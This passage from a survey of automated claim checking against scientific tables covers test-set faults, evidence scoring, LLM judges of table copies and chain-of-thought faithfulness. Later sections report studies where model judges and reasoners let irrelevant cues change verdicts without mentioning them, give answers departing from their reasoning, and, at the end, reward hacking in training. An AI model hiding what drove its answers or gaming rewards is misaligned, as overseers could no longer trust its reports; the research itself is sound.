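Some of the remaining errors come from faults in the test sets. Du and colleagues examined 20 SciTab claims that Qwen3-32B got wrong when it checked them by writing Python code. In 14 of them they found a fault in the data, such as a subjective claim, information missing from the table or a wrong label. When the model used database queries instead, they found such faults in only 7 of 20 errors, so the share is uncertain. Bao and colleagues attribute most of their system's remaining errors to wrong labels and to alterations that nobody could detect from the image.

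In *Table-Text Alignment*, Ho and colleagues reread SciTab's 868 supported and refuted claims and sorted the ambiguous ones into five types:

- *Table conversion errors.* In one table, the column heading "0" had merged with the value below it to give "0 87.9".
- *Missing context.* One claim gives a result in BLEU points, a measure of translation quality, but the table's columns are headed only "B" and "C". The paper explains the letters elsewhere.
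- *Unexpected claim types.* "Table 4 lists the EM/F1 score of different models" describes the table and leaves nothing to check.
- *Subjective adjectives.* Whether an improvement is "significant" or "substantial" depends on the reader's threshold, and some readers expect a statistical test.
- *Unclear claims.* One sentence begins "It closely matches the performance of ORACLE with only 0.40% absolute difference" and never identifies "it".

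A checker can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by trying each column in turn. In the last example, the "Ours" column trails the "Oracle" column by 0.76, 0.17 and 0.26 points in the three rows. The mean gap is 0.40, so "it" must be the paper's own method. A more cautious checker would answer "not enough information".

SciTab can label an unclear claim either "supported" or "not enough information". It labels both the ORACLE claim and the claim about BLEU points "supported". Yet when Lu and colleagues examined why other claims had the label "not enough information", the reasons included vague pronouns (8% of cases) and missing context from the paper (15%). Some "errors" on SciTab are therefore defensible readings. In practice, a checker would often do better to report what is unclear, but none of the three labels allows for that.

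### Right verdicts for other reasons

A correct label is weak evidence of how the checker chose it. For the claim "B beats A on both datasets", at least four lines of reasoning lead to the correct label, "refuted". The last column shows the label each would produce if B had scored 69.2 on Dataset 2, which would make the claim true.

| Reason for answering "refuted" | Is it sound? | Verdict if B had scored 69.2 |
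|---|---|---|
| On Dataset 2, B's 66.2 is below A's 68.0 | Yes | Supported, which is right |
| On Dataset 2, B's 66.2 is below A's 71.4 | No, 71.4 is A's score on Dataset 1 | Refuted, which is wrong |
| B has the higher score on Dataset 1, and lower is better | No, higher is better | Refuted, which is wrong |
| B's mean of 69.65 is below A's 69.70 | Yes, because two wins would give B the higher mean | Undecided, because a higher mean does not require two wins |

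The second reason contains a data referencing error of the kind described earlier. The third misjudges whether high or low values are better, which is a common mistake. Du and colleagues compared two ways of prompting Qwen3-32B on 50 SciTab claims and found six that the model got right only when it could query the table. In four of the six, plain step-by-step reasoning had failed because of this mistake. On a claim with mixed results, like this one, the mistake doesn't show in the verdict.

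Ho and colleagues tried to detect such cases by asking models for their evidence. Four researchers from the team confirmed the labels of the SciTab claims and marked the evidence cells for each one. They set aside unclear claims and unusable tables, which left 372 claims. The models then had to label each claim and list the cells needed to decide it, by row and column number. The table gives macro-F1 scores for both tasks, first with a plain prompt and then with four worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

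| Model | Verdict, plain | Cells, plain | Verdict, step by step | Cells, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (100 claims only) | 88.4 | 32.4 | 88.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.5 | 32.8 | 81.5 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.2 | 31.8 | 73.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.3 | 20.7 | 67.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 23.6 | 62.4 | 22.6 |

To measure how well people agree, a second annotator marked the cells for 137 of the claims and scored 78.0 against the first annotator's marks. The best model scored 50.8.

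The team also counted how often a model got both the verdict and the cells right. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 88 of its 100 claims but never listed exactly the cells that the annotator had marked. When any list with an F1 of at least 50 was accepted, it got both right for 30 claims and only the verdict right for 58. Qwen 2.5 72B got both right more often, for 44% of claims, and only the verdict right for 34%.

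The looser rule can accept faulty reasoning. In the example above, an annotator would mark 68.0 and 66.2. A checker that compared 66.2 with 71.4 would get one of the two cells right and score an F1 of exactly 50, so its faulty evidence would pass.

### What the wrong cells mean

The low cell scores have several possible explanations besides the unfaithful reasoning that Ho and colleagues suspected.

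The answer format may partly explain the low cell scores. Models rarely have to answer with lists of row and column numbers, as the team acknowledges, and a model could read the correct value but miscount its row. Four worked examples raised Qwen 2.5 72B's cell score from 32.8 to 46.7, but its verdict score by only about a point. The examples probably showed it what kind of list to produce rather than changing how it reached its verdicts. They barely helped GPT-4o, so the format may not explain its low score.

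Several sets of cells may also support the same verdict equally well. Either of B's scores is enough to refute "B scores above 75 on both datasets". If the annotator marks 73.1 and the model lists 66.2, the model gets no credit, although its answer is correct. The argument from the two means needs all four scores, so half of its cells would count as mistakes. Annotators face the same ambiguity, which is presumably part of why the second annotator scored only 78.0 against the first. The first had left out about a quarter of the cells that the second chose.

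The team's own counts also suggest that the cell lists have little to do with the verdicts. If a model's list reflected the evidence it had used, good lists should appear more often with right verdicts than with wrong ones. GPT-4o's list passed the looser rule for 30 of 88 right verdicts (34%) and 7 of 12 wrong ones (58%). Twelve cases are too few to show that good lists are more common with wrong verdicts, but there is no sign of the expected pattern. The two Llama models and the smaller Qwen show almost no relationship between lists and verdicts. Only Qwen 2.5 72B fits the expected pattern, with good lists for 57% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. Labelling a claim and listing its cells were separate tasks, so a list may not describe how the model had chosen its label.

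Whatever the cause, such poor agreement with people is a practical problem for anyone who wants a checker to point to its evidence.

Changing the input is a better test of what produced a verdict, as in the experiments with misleading cues discussed later. Ho and colleagues showed the models only the cells that annotators had marked. Llama 3.1 70B's verdict score rose from 75.2 to 80.1, so the other cells had apparently made its verdicts worse. Qwen 2.5 72B's score fell from 83.5 to 80.6. The marked cells are therefore nearly sufficient for reaching a verdict, but this does not show which cells a model uses when it has the whole table.

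The altered tables in *SciClaimEval* help show whether a model's verdict depends on the evidence, because the alteration targets the evidence for the claim. Ho and colleagues report that o4-mini labelled both versions correctly for 65.6% of the table pairs in the test set. In those cases its verdict changed when the evidence did, though a few may have been lucky guesses.

### Experts' reasons and models' reasons

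A model's reasons may be good even if they differ from a person's. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) examined this directly, using claims about the text of biomedical studies instead of tables. Each of the 84 false or misleading claims cites a real study and misrepresents it. For every claim, a fact-checking organization had published an expert's explanation of what was wrong. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B read the studies, gave a verdict on each claim and explained it.

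To compare the explanations, the team turned each one into a graph of its arguments. Each argument runs from the claim through the study's context and findings to a premise that exposes the mismatch, and then to one of nine types of fallacy, such as hasty generalization. An explanation that identifies two fallacies contains two arguments. A model's argument counted as *human-aligned* if it named the same fallacy as the expert's and its other parts had roughly the same meaning.

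If an argument did not match, the team checked first whether the study supported each part of it, and then whether it was relevant to the claim and sufficient to show that the claim was wrong. Arguments that passed counted as valid alternatives. The results below are percentages and, except in the first row, were obtained with the full text of each study and a detailed prompt.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
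|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "incorrect" without seeing the study | 84.9 | 76.6 | 82.1 |
| Verdict "incorrect" with the study | 74.6 | 44.6 | 73.4 |
| Claims with human-aligned reasoning | 32.1 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Arguments that were human-aligned | 19.0 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| Arguments accepted, including valid alternatives | 81.7 | 86.9 | 80.3 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B were about equally good at rejecting the claims, but GPT-5's reasoning matched the expert's about twice as often. When a model's argument differed from the expert's, the team still accepted it 77% of the time for GPT-5, 78% for Qwen3-32B and 85% for Claude. In one case, about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only to a hasty generalization. The model made the same objection and correctly added that the claim left out relevant evidence.

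So low agreement with an expert is poor evidence of bad reasoning, and another reason for caution about the cell scores. An expert writing for the public does not list every fault in a claim. The fallacy labels are also hard to apply consistently. The models agreed only moderately with each other about which ones applied (kappa between 0.43 and 0.51), so two people could make much the same argument and still end up with different labels.

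The acceptance rates are probably too high. The three models that judged relevance and sufficiency also wrote the arguments being tested. A partly automated check of whether the study supported each argument rejected many of them. One of the authors then reviewed the rejections, knowing which model had written each argument. This review raised the share of all Qwen3-32B's arguments that were unlike the expert's but supported by the study from 49.6% to 81.1%.

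The first row of the table shows that all three models rejected more of the claims when they had not seen the study. The claims or the published fact-checks may have been in their training data, or the models may tend to reject health claims of this sort. In either case, a model can reach the right verdict without using the evidence, then find sound objections in the study when it has to explain the verdict. Such an explanation would be grounded in the study but not faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

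Every claim in the set is false or misleading, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would get a perfect score on verdicts. The experiment cannot measure how often these models would reject a true claim. Claude's low score could reflect poor judgment or a general reluctance to reject claims, which would help it on accurate ones. Ghafoor and colleagues would need a matching set of accurate claims to tell the difference.

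## Judging whether a table was copied correctly

Checking a claim against a table assumes the table is correct, so even a sound checker can reach wrong verdicts if software made errors when copying the table from a PDF. Copy checking looks for these errors, using either a fixed rule or a model as judge.

### A score based on edits

The usual rule-based score is tree-edit-distance-based similarity, or TEDS, which *Image-based table recognition* (2019) introduced. It treats a table written in HTML, the markup language of web pages, as a tree. The table is the root, the header and body branch off it, the rows branch off those, and the cells are the leaves. A program finds the cheapest set of edits that turns one tree into the other. Adding, removing or relabelling a node costs 1. Changing the text of a cell costs between 0 and 1, depending on the share of its characters that differ. If the edits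 cost *d* in total, then

TEDS = 1 − *d* / max(nodes in the copy, nodes in the original)

and identical tables score 1.

The earlier table of Methods A and B has 15 nodes: the table, its header and body, three rows and nine cells. Four different faults in a copy would have these effects:

| Fault in the copy | Cost *d* | TEDS | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1 becomes 731 | 0.25 | 0.983 | One score is ten times too high |
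| 73.1 has two stray asterisks on each side | 0.5 | 0.967 | None |
| 68.0 and 66.2 change places | 1 | 0.933 | B now beats A on both datasets |
| The three header cells carry the tag for ordinary cells | 3 | 0.800 | None |

A lost decimal point, such as the change from 1.12 to 112 in Horn and Keuper's example, alters one character out of four and lowers the score the least. In a larger table, with 20 rows and 10 columns, it would lower the score only to 0.999, while ten mislabelled header cells would lower it to 0.955.

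Other rule-based scores solve part of the problem. GriTS compares tables as grids and, as *PubTables-v2* (2025) explains, ignores the header tags that TEDS counts. But it still compares cell text character by character, so a lost decimal point lowers the score only slightly. A structure-only version of TEDS ignores the text and would give the first three copies in the table a perfect score.

### Comparing judges with people

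To test whether language models do better, Horn and Keuper needed originals they knew to be exact. They took the LaTeX source of tables from papers posted in December 2025, typeset the tables on new pages among filler text, and ran 21 PDF parsers on those pages. For tables in real documents, somebody usually has to write out the correct version by hand, as annotators did for the 916 table images in *From Diagnosis to Correction* (2026).

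Three people then rated the same 518 pairs of original and copied tables from 0 to 10, based on whether the copy kept the values, the headers and the links between them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, was 0.77. Two raters' scores for the same pair differed by 1.2 points on average.

Eight models, each given the original, rated the same pairs. The table shows how some of their scores correlated with the mean human score. The full prompt described what to look for and had the model list errors before scoring, while the short prompt was a single line asking how well the tables matched.

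| Judge or score | Full prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.939 | 0.891 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 0.929 | 0.907 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.924 | 0.851 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.809 | 0.718 |
| Mistral Small | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| GriTS, content only | 0.701 | – |
| TEDS | 0.684 | – |

With the full prompt, even the weakest judge beat the best rule-based score. The top judges also did about as well as a single human rater, whose scores correlated with the mean of the other two raters' scores at 0.84 to 0.93. This comparison slightly favours the models because they were compared with the mean of all three raters, which is less noisy than a mean of two.

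To help the raters catch small errors in large tables, the rating screen showed possible differences found by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have biased the ratings toward Claude, the highest-scoring model. Horn and Keuper acknowledge this confound but argue that its effect must be small, since Gemma and Gemini were not used to write the hints and scored less than 0.02 below Claude.

This limits any advantage particular to Claude, but the hints could have helped all the models. If models tend to notice and miss the same errors, hints from any one of them would move the human ratings closer to those of all the models. The leading judges did correlate more closely with each other (0.93 to 0.95) than the raters did (0.81 to 0.91). Shared hints would also have made the raters agree more with each other. But people without help overlook errors in large tables, so the hints may have made the ratings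 more accurate. Collecting some ratings without hints would have helped to separate these effects. Still, hints alone are unlikely to explain the gap of 0.24 between Gemini and TEDS.

The choice of score changes which parsers look good. GLM-4.5V and MinerU2.5 both had a TEDS of 0.78, but Gemma, which Horn and Keuper chose as the judge for their ranking, gave GLM-4.5V an average of 7.98 and MinerU2.5 an average of 6.49. An average can also hide how a parser handles individual tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.02 as a parser because it often left out whole tables, but it copied most of the others almost perfectly. For someone collecting results, a missing table may be less harmful than a corrupted one.

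### Judging without a correct copy

Someone converting a new PDF has no correct copy to compare the result with. The judge can look at an image of the original, but it can misread the image just as the parser can. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested whether judges can improve a table's conversion without a correct copy.

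Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted a picture of each table into HTML. The same model then judged the result, scoring it from 0 to 100 and listing errors, and used that feedback to revise it. Seven revisions produced eight versions of each table, including the first. Kim measured each version's TEDS against a correct copy that the model never saw. The tests covered 476 tables from financial reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from a mixture of documents (OmniDocBench). The results below are average changes in TEDS from the first version.

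| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| The last one | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Highest judge score, ties broken at random | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Highest judge score, earliest version if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| The best one according to TEDS | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The loop produced better versions, but the judge mostly failed to pick them. Kim also tried accepting a revision only if its score was higher by some margin. A margin of 20 points gained 0.012 on OmniDocBench, though Kim chose that margin after seeing the results. No margin helped on FinTabNet, and the margins that avoided a loss did so by rejecting every revision. No selection or acceptance rule improved on the first version in both sets.

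One reason is that the scores carried little information. The judge gave two differing versions of a table the same score 49% of the time on FinTabNet and 38% on OmniDocBench. When it scored the same version three times, all three scores matched in only 68.6% of cases. Other judges gave tied scores less often, but their rankings did not agree with TEDS any better.

Kim relies on TEDS, which, as described above, penalizes harmless changes of markup. In one financial table, the correct copy had a section label in an ordinary cell of the first column. The judge complained that this obscured the hierarchy, and the model turned the label into a heading across the full width. That change lowers the TEDS score, but a reader would lose little or nothing. Kim notes that the structure-only version of TEDS fell as well, but that version depends on the same conventions. Without human ratings, we can't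 tell how many of the losses would have mattered to anyone. The tied and unstable scores are firmer evidence against the judge, because they don't depend on TEDS in the same way.

The judge's comments probably did not cause the damage. On the 99 tables that Kim could compare, the average loss was the same when the model received only a general request to improve its output. In a separate run without comments, telling the model to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it cut the share of FinTabNet tables with a severe loss from 3.6% to 0.8%.

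### Why the two results are compatible

Horn and Keuper's judges were given the correct values. If one table had 1.12 and the other had 112, for example, they only had to detect the difference. Kim's judge had to read the value from a picture and also decide how a correct copy should be laid out, so it could apply its own criteria for headings.

The two studies also asked for different kinds of decision. Horn and Keuper's pairs came from parsers of very uneven quality, so a judge could reach a high correlation largely by telling good copies from terrible ones. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, then even with a correlation of 0.93, a prediction of the human score from the judge's would typically be off by about 1.1 points. Over the 451 tables in the parser ranking, such errors would mostly cancel out if they were independent, and the average would be off by only about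 0.05. But an error of 1.1 points could easily hide the difference between two copies of one table that disagree in a single cell.

The same thing happens outside tables. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a judge of chatbot answers whose scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When the judge chose the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. Having the judge compare two answers directly worked much better in Landesberg's test, but not in Kim's.

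Larger differences are easier to judge. Kim repeated the experiment on 100 tables, with five other models writing the copies. One of these models made poor first attempts and had the most room to improve. For that model, choosing copies by the judge's score beat choosing at random, regardless of how ties were broken.

Neither study gave the same judge the same tables with and without a correct copy for reference, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the missing reference. Two academic studies suggest that a reference is not enough. *TabXEval* (Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) altered each of 50 tables in five ways and had experts rank the results. GPT-4o scored the copies from 0 to 10 against the original, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the experts' rankings (1 would mean the same order). *TabReX* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 710 tables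 with twelve altered copies each, half of them with only harmless changes, and the same kind of score reached a correlation of 0.49.

Both teams did better by splitting the task. Their systems first match rows, columns and cells, using fixed rules and then a model for the doubtful cases, and then compare the contents. Pancholi and colleagues' system had a correlation of 0.44 on their own tables and 0.80 on the larger set. Anvekar and colleagues' system reached 0.75 on the larger set using a written summary instead of the original table. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the rankers followed guidelines about missing rows, columns and cells, which the systems also count. On tables that models had actually generated from text, the correlations were only 0.24 for the older system and 0.39 for the newer one.

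### False alarms on matching tables

Billa, Hu and Agarwal (2026), in *The false positive problem*, measured how often a judge objects to a perfect copy, which a correlation doesn't show. They converted tables from public documents into HTML and then turned the HTML back into pictures. Each new picture matched its HTML even if the conversion had misread the document, so any error a judge reported was a false alarm. They gave seven frontier models 538 of these pairs of pictures and HTML, and another 538 with one deliberate error each.

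The article reports false alarms at "non-trivial rates". GPT-5.6 Sol raised them more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Luna was more cautious but missed many of the deliberate errors, including one that made text in the body of a table bold and italic.

All this comes from Reducto, which sells table parsing and has an interest in the result, since false alarms make parsers like its own look worse. Reducto also used its own parser to make the pairs, but it has published them along with the prompts, so others can repeat the test. Pancholi and colleagues provide some independent evidence of the same problem. They found that TabEval, an earlier method that uses a model to break tables into statements, flagged tables that had a new format but the same meaning.

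In one of Reducto's examples, a table contained the misspelled heading "Pre-Primany / Primany", and the HTML reproduced it exactly. Five models wrongly rejected the copy, and their stated reason was that the picture showed "Primary". *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) describes how models that transcribe text from images also tend to override visible text because it is improbable. This is a particular problem when the copy will be used to look for errors in a paper, because the copy has to preserve the original's mistakes.

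When most copies are right, false alarms can outnumber real errors, as with Critic-4B, the small critic described earlier. If one table in fifty had an error, and a judge caught 90% of the faulty tables but also flagged 10% of the others, only about one in six of its flags would be correct. Billa and colleagues recommend asking about content, structure and formatting separately and giving the judge a reference where possible. They report that this made false alarms rare enough for the company to use judges in its evaluations.

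### Numbers copied from other papers

Authors also copy tables by hand, for instance when they take the scores of older methods from the papers that introduced them. A reference exists in this case, but the checker has to find it. Shin, Xie and Albanie made an early attempt at this in *arXiVeri* (2023). Their checker had to find the source table in the cited paper, then match the cells that the two tables shared. This was difficult even for GPT-4.

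Once the cells are matched, code can compare the numbers exactly, so a lost decimal point is as easy to catch as any other difference. Someone still has to decide what a difference means, because whoever copied the table may have rounded the score or rerun the older method.

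## Written reasons that omit what moved the verdict

The most common indirect test of faithfulness is the *cue test*. Researchers add a detail that should make no difference, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the detail.

The earlier table refutes the claim "B beats A on both datasets", because B scores 66.2 on Dataset 2 and A scores 68.0. A checker might answer "refuted" when it sees only the claim and the table, but "supported" when the prompt also says that a senior reviewer has confirmed the claim. If the checker always gives the same verdict for the same input, the added sentence must have caused the change. Reasoning that cites the reviewer would let a reader discount the verdict, but reasoning that calls 66.2 and 68.0 too close to count as a loss would omit the cause of the change. If the verdict had stayed the same, the test would have revealed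 little about the reasoning, because there would have been no influence to report.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that when something in the prompt biased a model toward an answer, the model justified that answer in its chain of thought without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave hints to models trained to reason at length. The models often followed the hints but rarely acknowledged them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found models justifying answers after the fact with reasoning they had not used to reach them.

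### Judges and made-up labels

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the cue test to models acting as judges. Each judge chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Below each pair, the prompt gave made-up labels for the texts, such as a date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. The judge then saw the same pair with the labels swapped.

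The first study tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with labels for the date and the type of author (human, expert, language model or unknown). *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

Both papers define the *verdict shift rate* as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but they calculate the net difference between two selection rates. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when it was labeled 2025 and in 42% when it was labeled 1950, which gives a shift of 30 points. If, in 100 pairs, 40 verdicts had followed the newer date and 10 the older one, the shift would still be 30 points, although 50 verdicts had flipped. Selection rates of 72% and 42% are compatible with anything from 30 to 86 flips in 100 pairs. For the same reason, a label may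 have affected verdicts even when the shift is near zero.

The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of written reasons that mention the label. The table gives both rates, in percent, for five of the six judges when the labels were dates.

| Judge | ELI5, shift | ELI5, acknowledged | LitBench, shift | LitBench, acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
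| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on LitBench (71 points) and never mentioned the dates on either dataset.

A reader of GPT-4o's reasons would not have known that the dates affected its verdicts. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates when judging factual answers but almost never when judging stories, even though the dates affected their verdicts on stories nearly as much. So a judge that mentions a cue in one task may not mention it in another.

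A mention of the label also doesn't prove that the label mattered. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, yet the net shift in its verdicts was only 3 points. When the labels described the author's education, its verdicts on the stories shifted by 74 points, but it mentioned the label in 13% of its reasons.

With only 100 pairs per test, the smaller shifts could be due to chance. On ELI5, for example, GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as machine-written by 4 points in the first study and 6 in the second. A 30-point shift is too large to be due to chance, even if 86 verdicts had flipped. The two studies report the same shifts for GPT-4o with date labels, so the second may have reused the first's results and should not count as independent confirmation.

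### How far this applies to checking tables

The output format made the reasons unlikely to explain the decision. Each judge had to give its choice first, so it had already committed to a verdict when it wrote its reason. The prompt also asked why the chosen response was better, which encouraged the judge to argue for the winner rather than report what influenced its choice. A checker that works through a table before answering might mention more of what influenced its verdict.

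Some of the labels were also arguably relevant, since a factual answer from 1950 may be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right. A judge could reasonably give these labels some weight, but its written reason would still be misleading if it left them out. A judge checking a table has less reason to consider such details, because who wrote a claim doesn't affect whether 66.2 is below 68.0.

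Choosing between two decent stories takes a lot of judgment, so a label can easily influence the choice. Checking a claim that depends on two table cells takes much less, so cues would probably change fewer verdicts there. They might have more effect on claims such as "B is substantially better", where the checker has to decide what counts as substantial. These expectations are untested, since neither study used tables and the judges were all models from 2024 or 2025.

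### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue against treating every omission as unfaithful in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. A model's answer comes from a large calculation spread across the network, and a few sentences have to leave most of it out. Reasoning that doesn't mention a cue may be incomplete but still accurately describe part of how the model reached its answer.

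They began by repeating the usual test on multiple-choice questions with three kinds of hint. The first was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The second was metadata containing the answer. The third was black squares marking the correct options in some worked examples and the suggested option in the question. They then looked only at responses that had switched to the suggested answer.

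For three small models, roughly 80% or more of these responses did not credit the hint, and almost none credited the metadata or the squares. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, acknowledged the professor more often. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, it switched to his suggestion 84 times and credited him in 29 of those responses.

Zaman and Srivastava then tested whether the reasoning that had left out the hint affected the answer. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. On OpenbookQA, the answer changed in 31 of the 55 responses in which Qwen3-32B had not credited the professor, and in 47 of 65 with the black squares. But on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the answer changed in none of the 160 responses tested with the metadata hint.

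A second test used *causal mediation analysis*, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. In one example, a model was asked whether a coin could travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it wrote that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin, and answered no. When it was told that the professor thought the answer was yes, it did not mention the professor and instead wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin along.

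To measure the *indirect effect*, the researchers kept the original question and swapped in the reasoning written after the hint:

indirect effect = *p*(question without hint, reasoning written with hint) − *p*(question without hint, reasoning written without hint)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the suggested answer. The *direct effect* comes from the opposite swap, which adds the hint to the question but keeps the original reasoning. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The text about low viscosity would therefore tend to push a model toward "yes" even if the question had not mentioned the professor. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, which gave the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger with the squares.

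This is good evidence that reasoning can help produce an answer even when it omits a hint, so it is not always written afterwards to justify the answer. But reasoning that affects an answer can still fail to report what caused it. In the mercury example, the model may have used the argument about viscosity, but it changed that argument because of the professor, and its reasoning gives no sign of this.

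The disagreement is therefore partly about what "faithful" means. The second answer about mercury may count as faithful if reasoning only has to describe steps the model used, but not if it must also report what made the model choose those steps. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the cue test is a useful measure of whether models report a known influence, and they do not argue that all reasoning is faithful. Under either definition, someone relying on a checker cannot tell from its reasoning that an irrelevant detail changed the verdict.

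### Sampling more responses

Zaman and Srivastava also argued that if models leave out a hint only to be brief, some of their responses should mention it. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that switched to the suggested answer. If *n* responses switched and *c* of them credited the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one that credits it is

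1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*.

This chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint and 16 responses. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and it barely rose with the other two hints. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with the professor's hint as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

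The measure makes acknowledgment look more common than it is in a single response. A model that credited the professor in one response out of ten would reach 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶) with 16 independent responses, but someone who read only one would usually find no mention of him. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if models acknowledged hints at random, all three hints should show similar growth. But a model that credited a hint once in a thousand responses would reach less than 2% with 16, so its growth would also look flat.

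There is a further problem with how they counted acknowledgments. A keyword search would not do, because a response can mention the professor only to disagree with him. They therefore had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, judge whether each response said that the hint had influenced it. To test this judge, they labelled 100 responses by hand and also tried GPT-4o on them. The error rates they report imply these counts:

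| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Found, out of 16 real acknowledgments | 5 | 4 |
| False alarms, out of 84 other responses | 9 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% |

gpt-oss-20b therefore had a recall (true-positive rate) of only 31% and a precision of 36%. It would have been more accurate (84%) if it had never reported an acknowledgment.

These errors have little effect on the overall rate of omission because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. The judge counted 14 acknowledgments, and the human labels showed 16. The errors matter much more when a single acknowledgment among many responses counts as a success. If the judge raised false alarms at random at the measured rate of 9 in 84, it would flag at least one of 16 responses that contain no acknowledgment 84% of the time, which is close to Gemma's result.

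The judge rarely flagged responses to the other hints, as their flat curves show, so its false alarms are probably not random. They could still account for much of the rise with the professor's hint. To check their other tests, Zaman and Srivastava used responses containing no words from the hint. On these they repeated the test with the three dots and another that made models unlearn individual reasoning steps. The results were similar, which supports their conclusion that reasoning can matter when it omits a hint but does not fix the problem with sampling.

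### Answers that depart from the reasoning

A model can also give a different answer from the one its reasoning supports. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in two tasks. In one, a model finished a sentence likely to lead to toxic text. In the other, it continued C or C++ code from just before a line known to be insecure. The prompts included instructions meant to provoke bad output.

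The team drew 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts in each task. For every chain, their program explored the answers that could follow, starting with the most probable, and applied a deterministic check to each one. It added up the probabilities of the answers that failed. Once the total passed 10%, the program certified the answer as risky, since the unexplored answers could not lower it.

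The researchers called a chain safe if it contained a decision to refuse the toxic request or if its last piece of draft code passed the security check. The table shows how often a risky answer followed a safe chain.

| Model and task | After a safe chain | After any other chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, toxicity | 6 of 103 (5.8%) | 232 of 397 (58%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, toxicity | 9 of 301 (3.0%) | 101 of 199 (51%) |
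| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, code | 11 of 49 (22%) | 219 of 451 (49%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, code | 80 of 164 (49%) | 285 of 336 (85%) |

Risky answers were much less common after a safe chain in every case, so the reasoning was informative. But for code they were still common enough that a reader could not rely on the chain alone. The low figures for toxicity are minimums, because a refusal can take many forms, each with a small probability. For 291 of Qwen's 301 refusing chains, the program could not establish whether the answer was risky or safe.

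The figures for code do not necessarily mean that the models changed their approach between draft and answer. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft code passed the check because it stopped before the insecure line, which the model wrote only in its answer.

The same thing could happen when a model checks a table. Given the claim "B beats A on both datasets", a checker might write that B's 73.1 beats A's 71.4 on Dataset 1 and then answer "supported". Its written reason would be true but would omit the comparison on the other dataset, which refutes the claim. A reader can catch this omission with two datasets but could easily miss it with twenty.

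### Training and hidden shortcuts

Training can make omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

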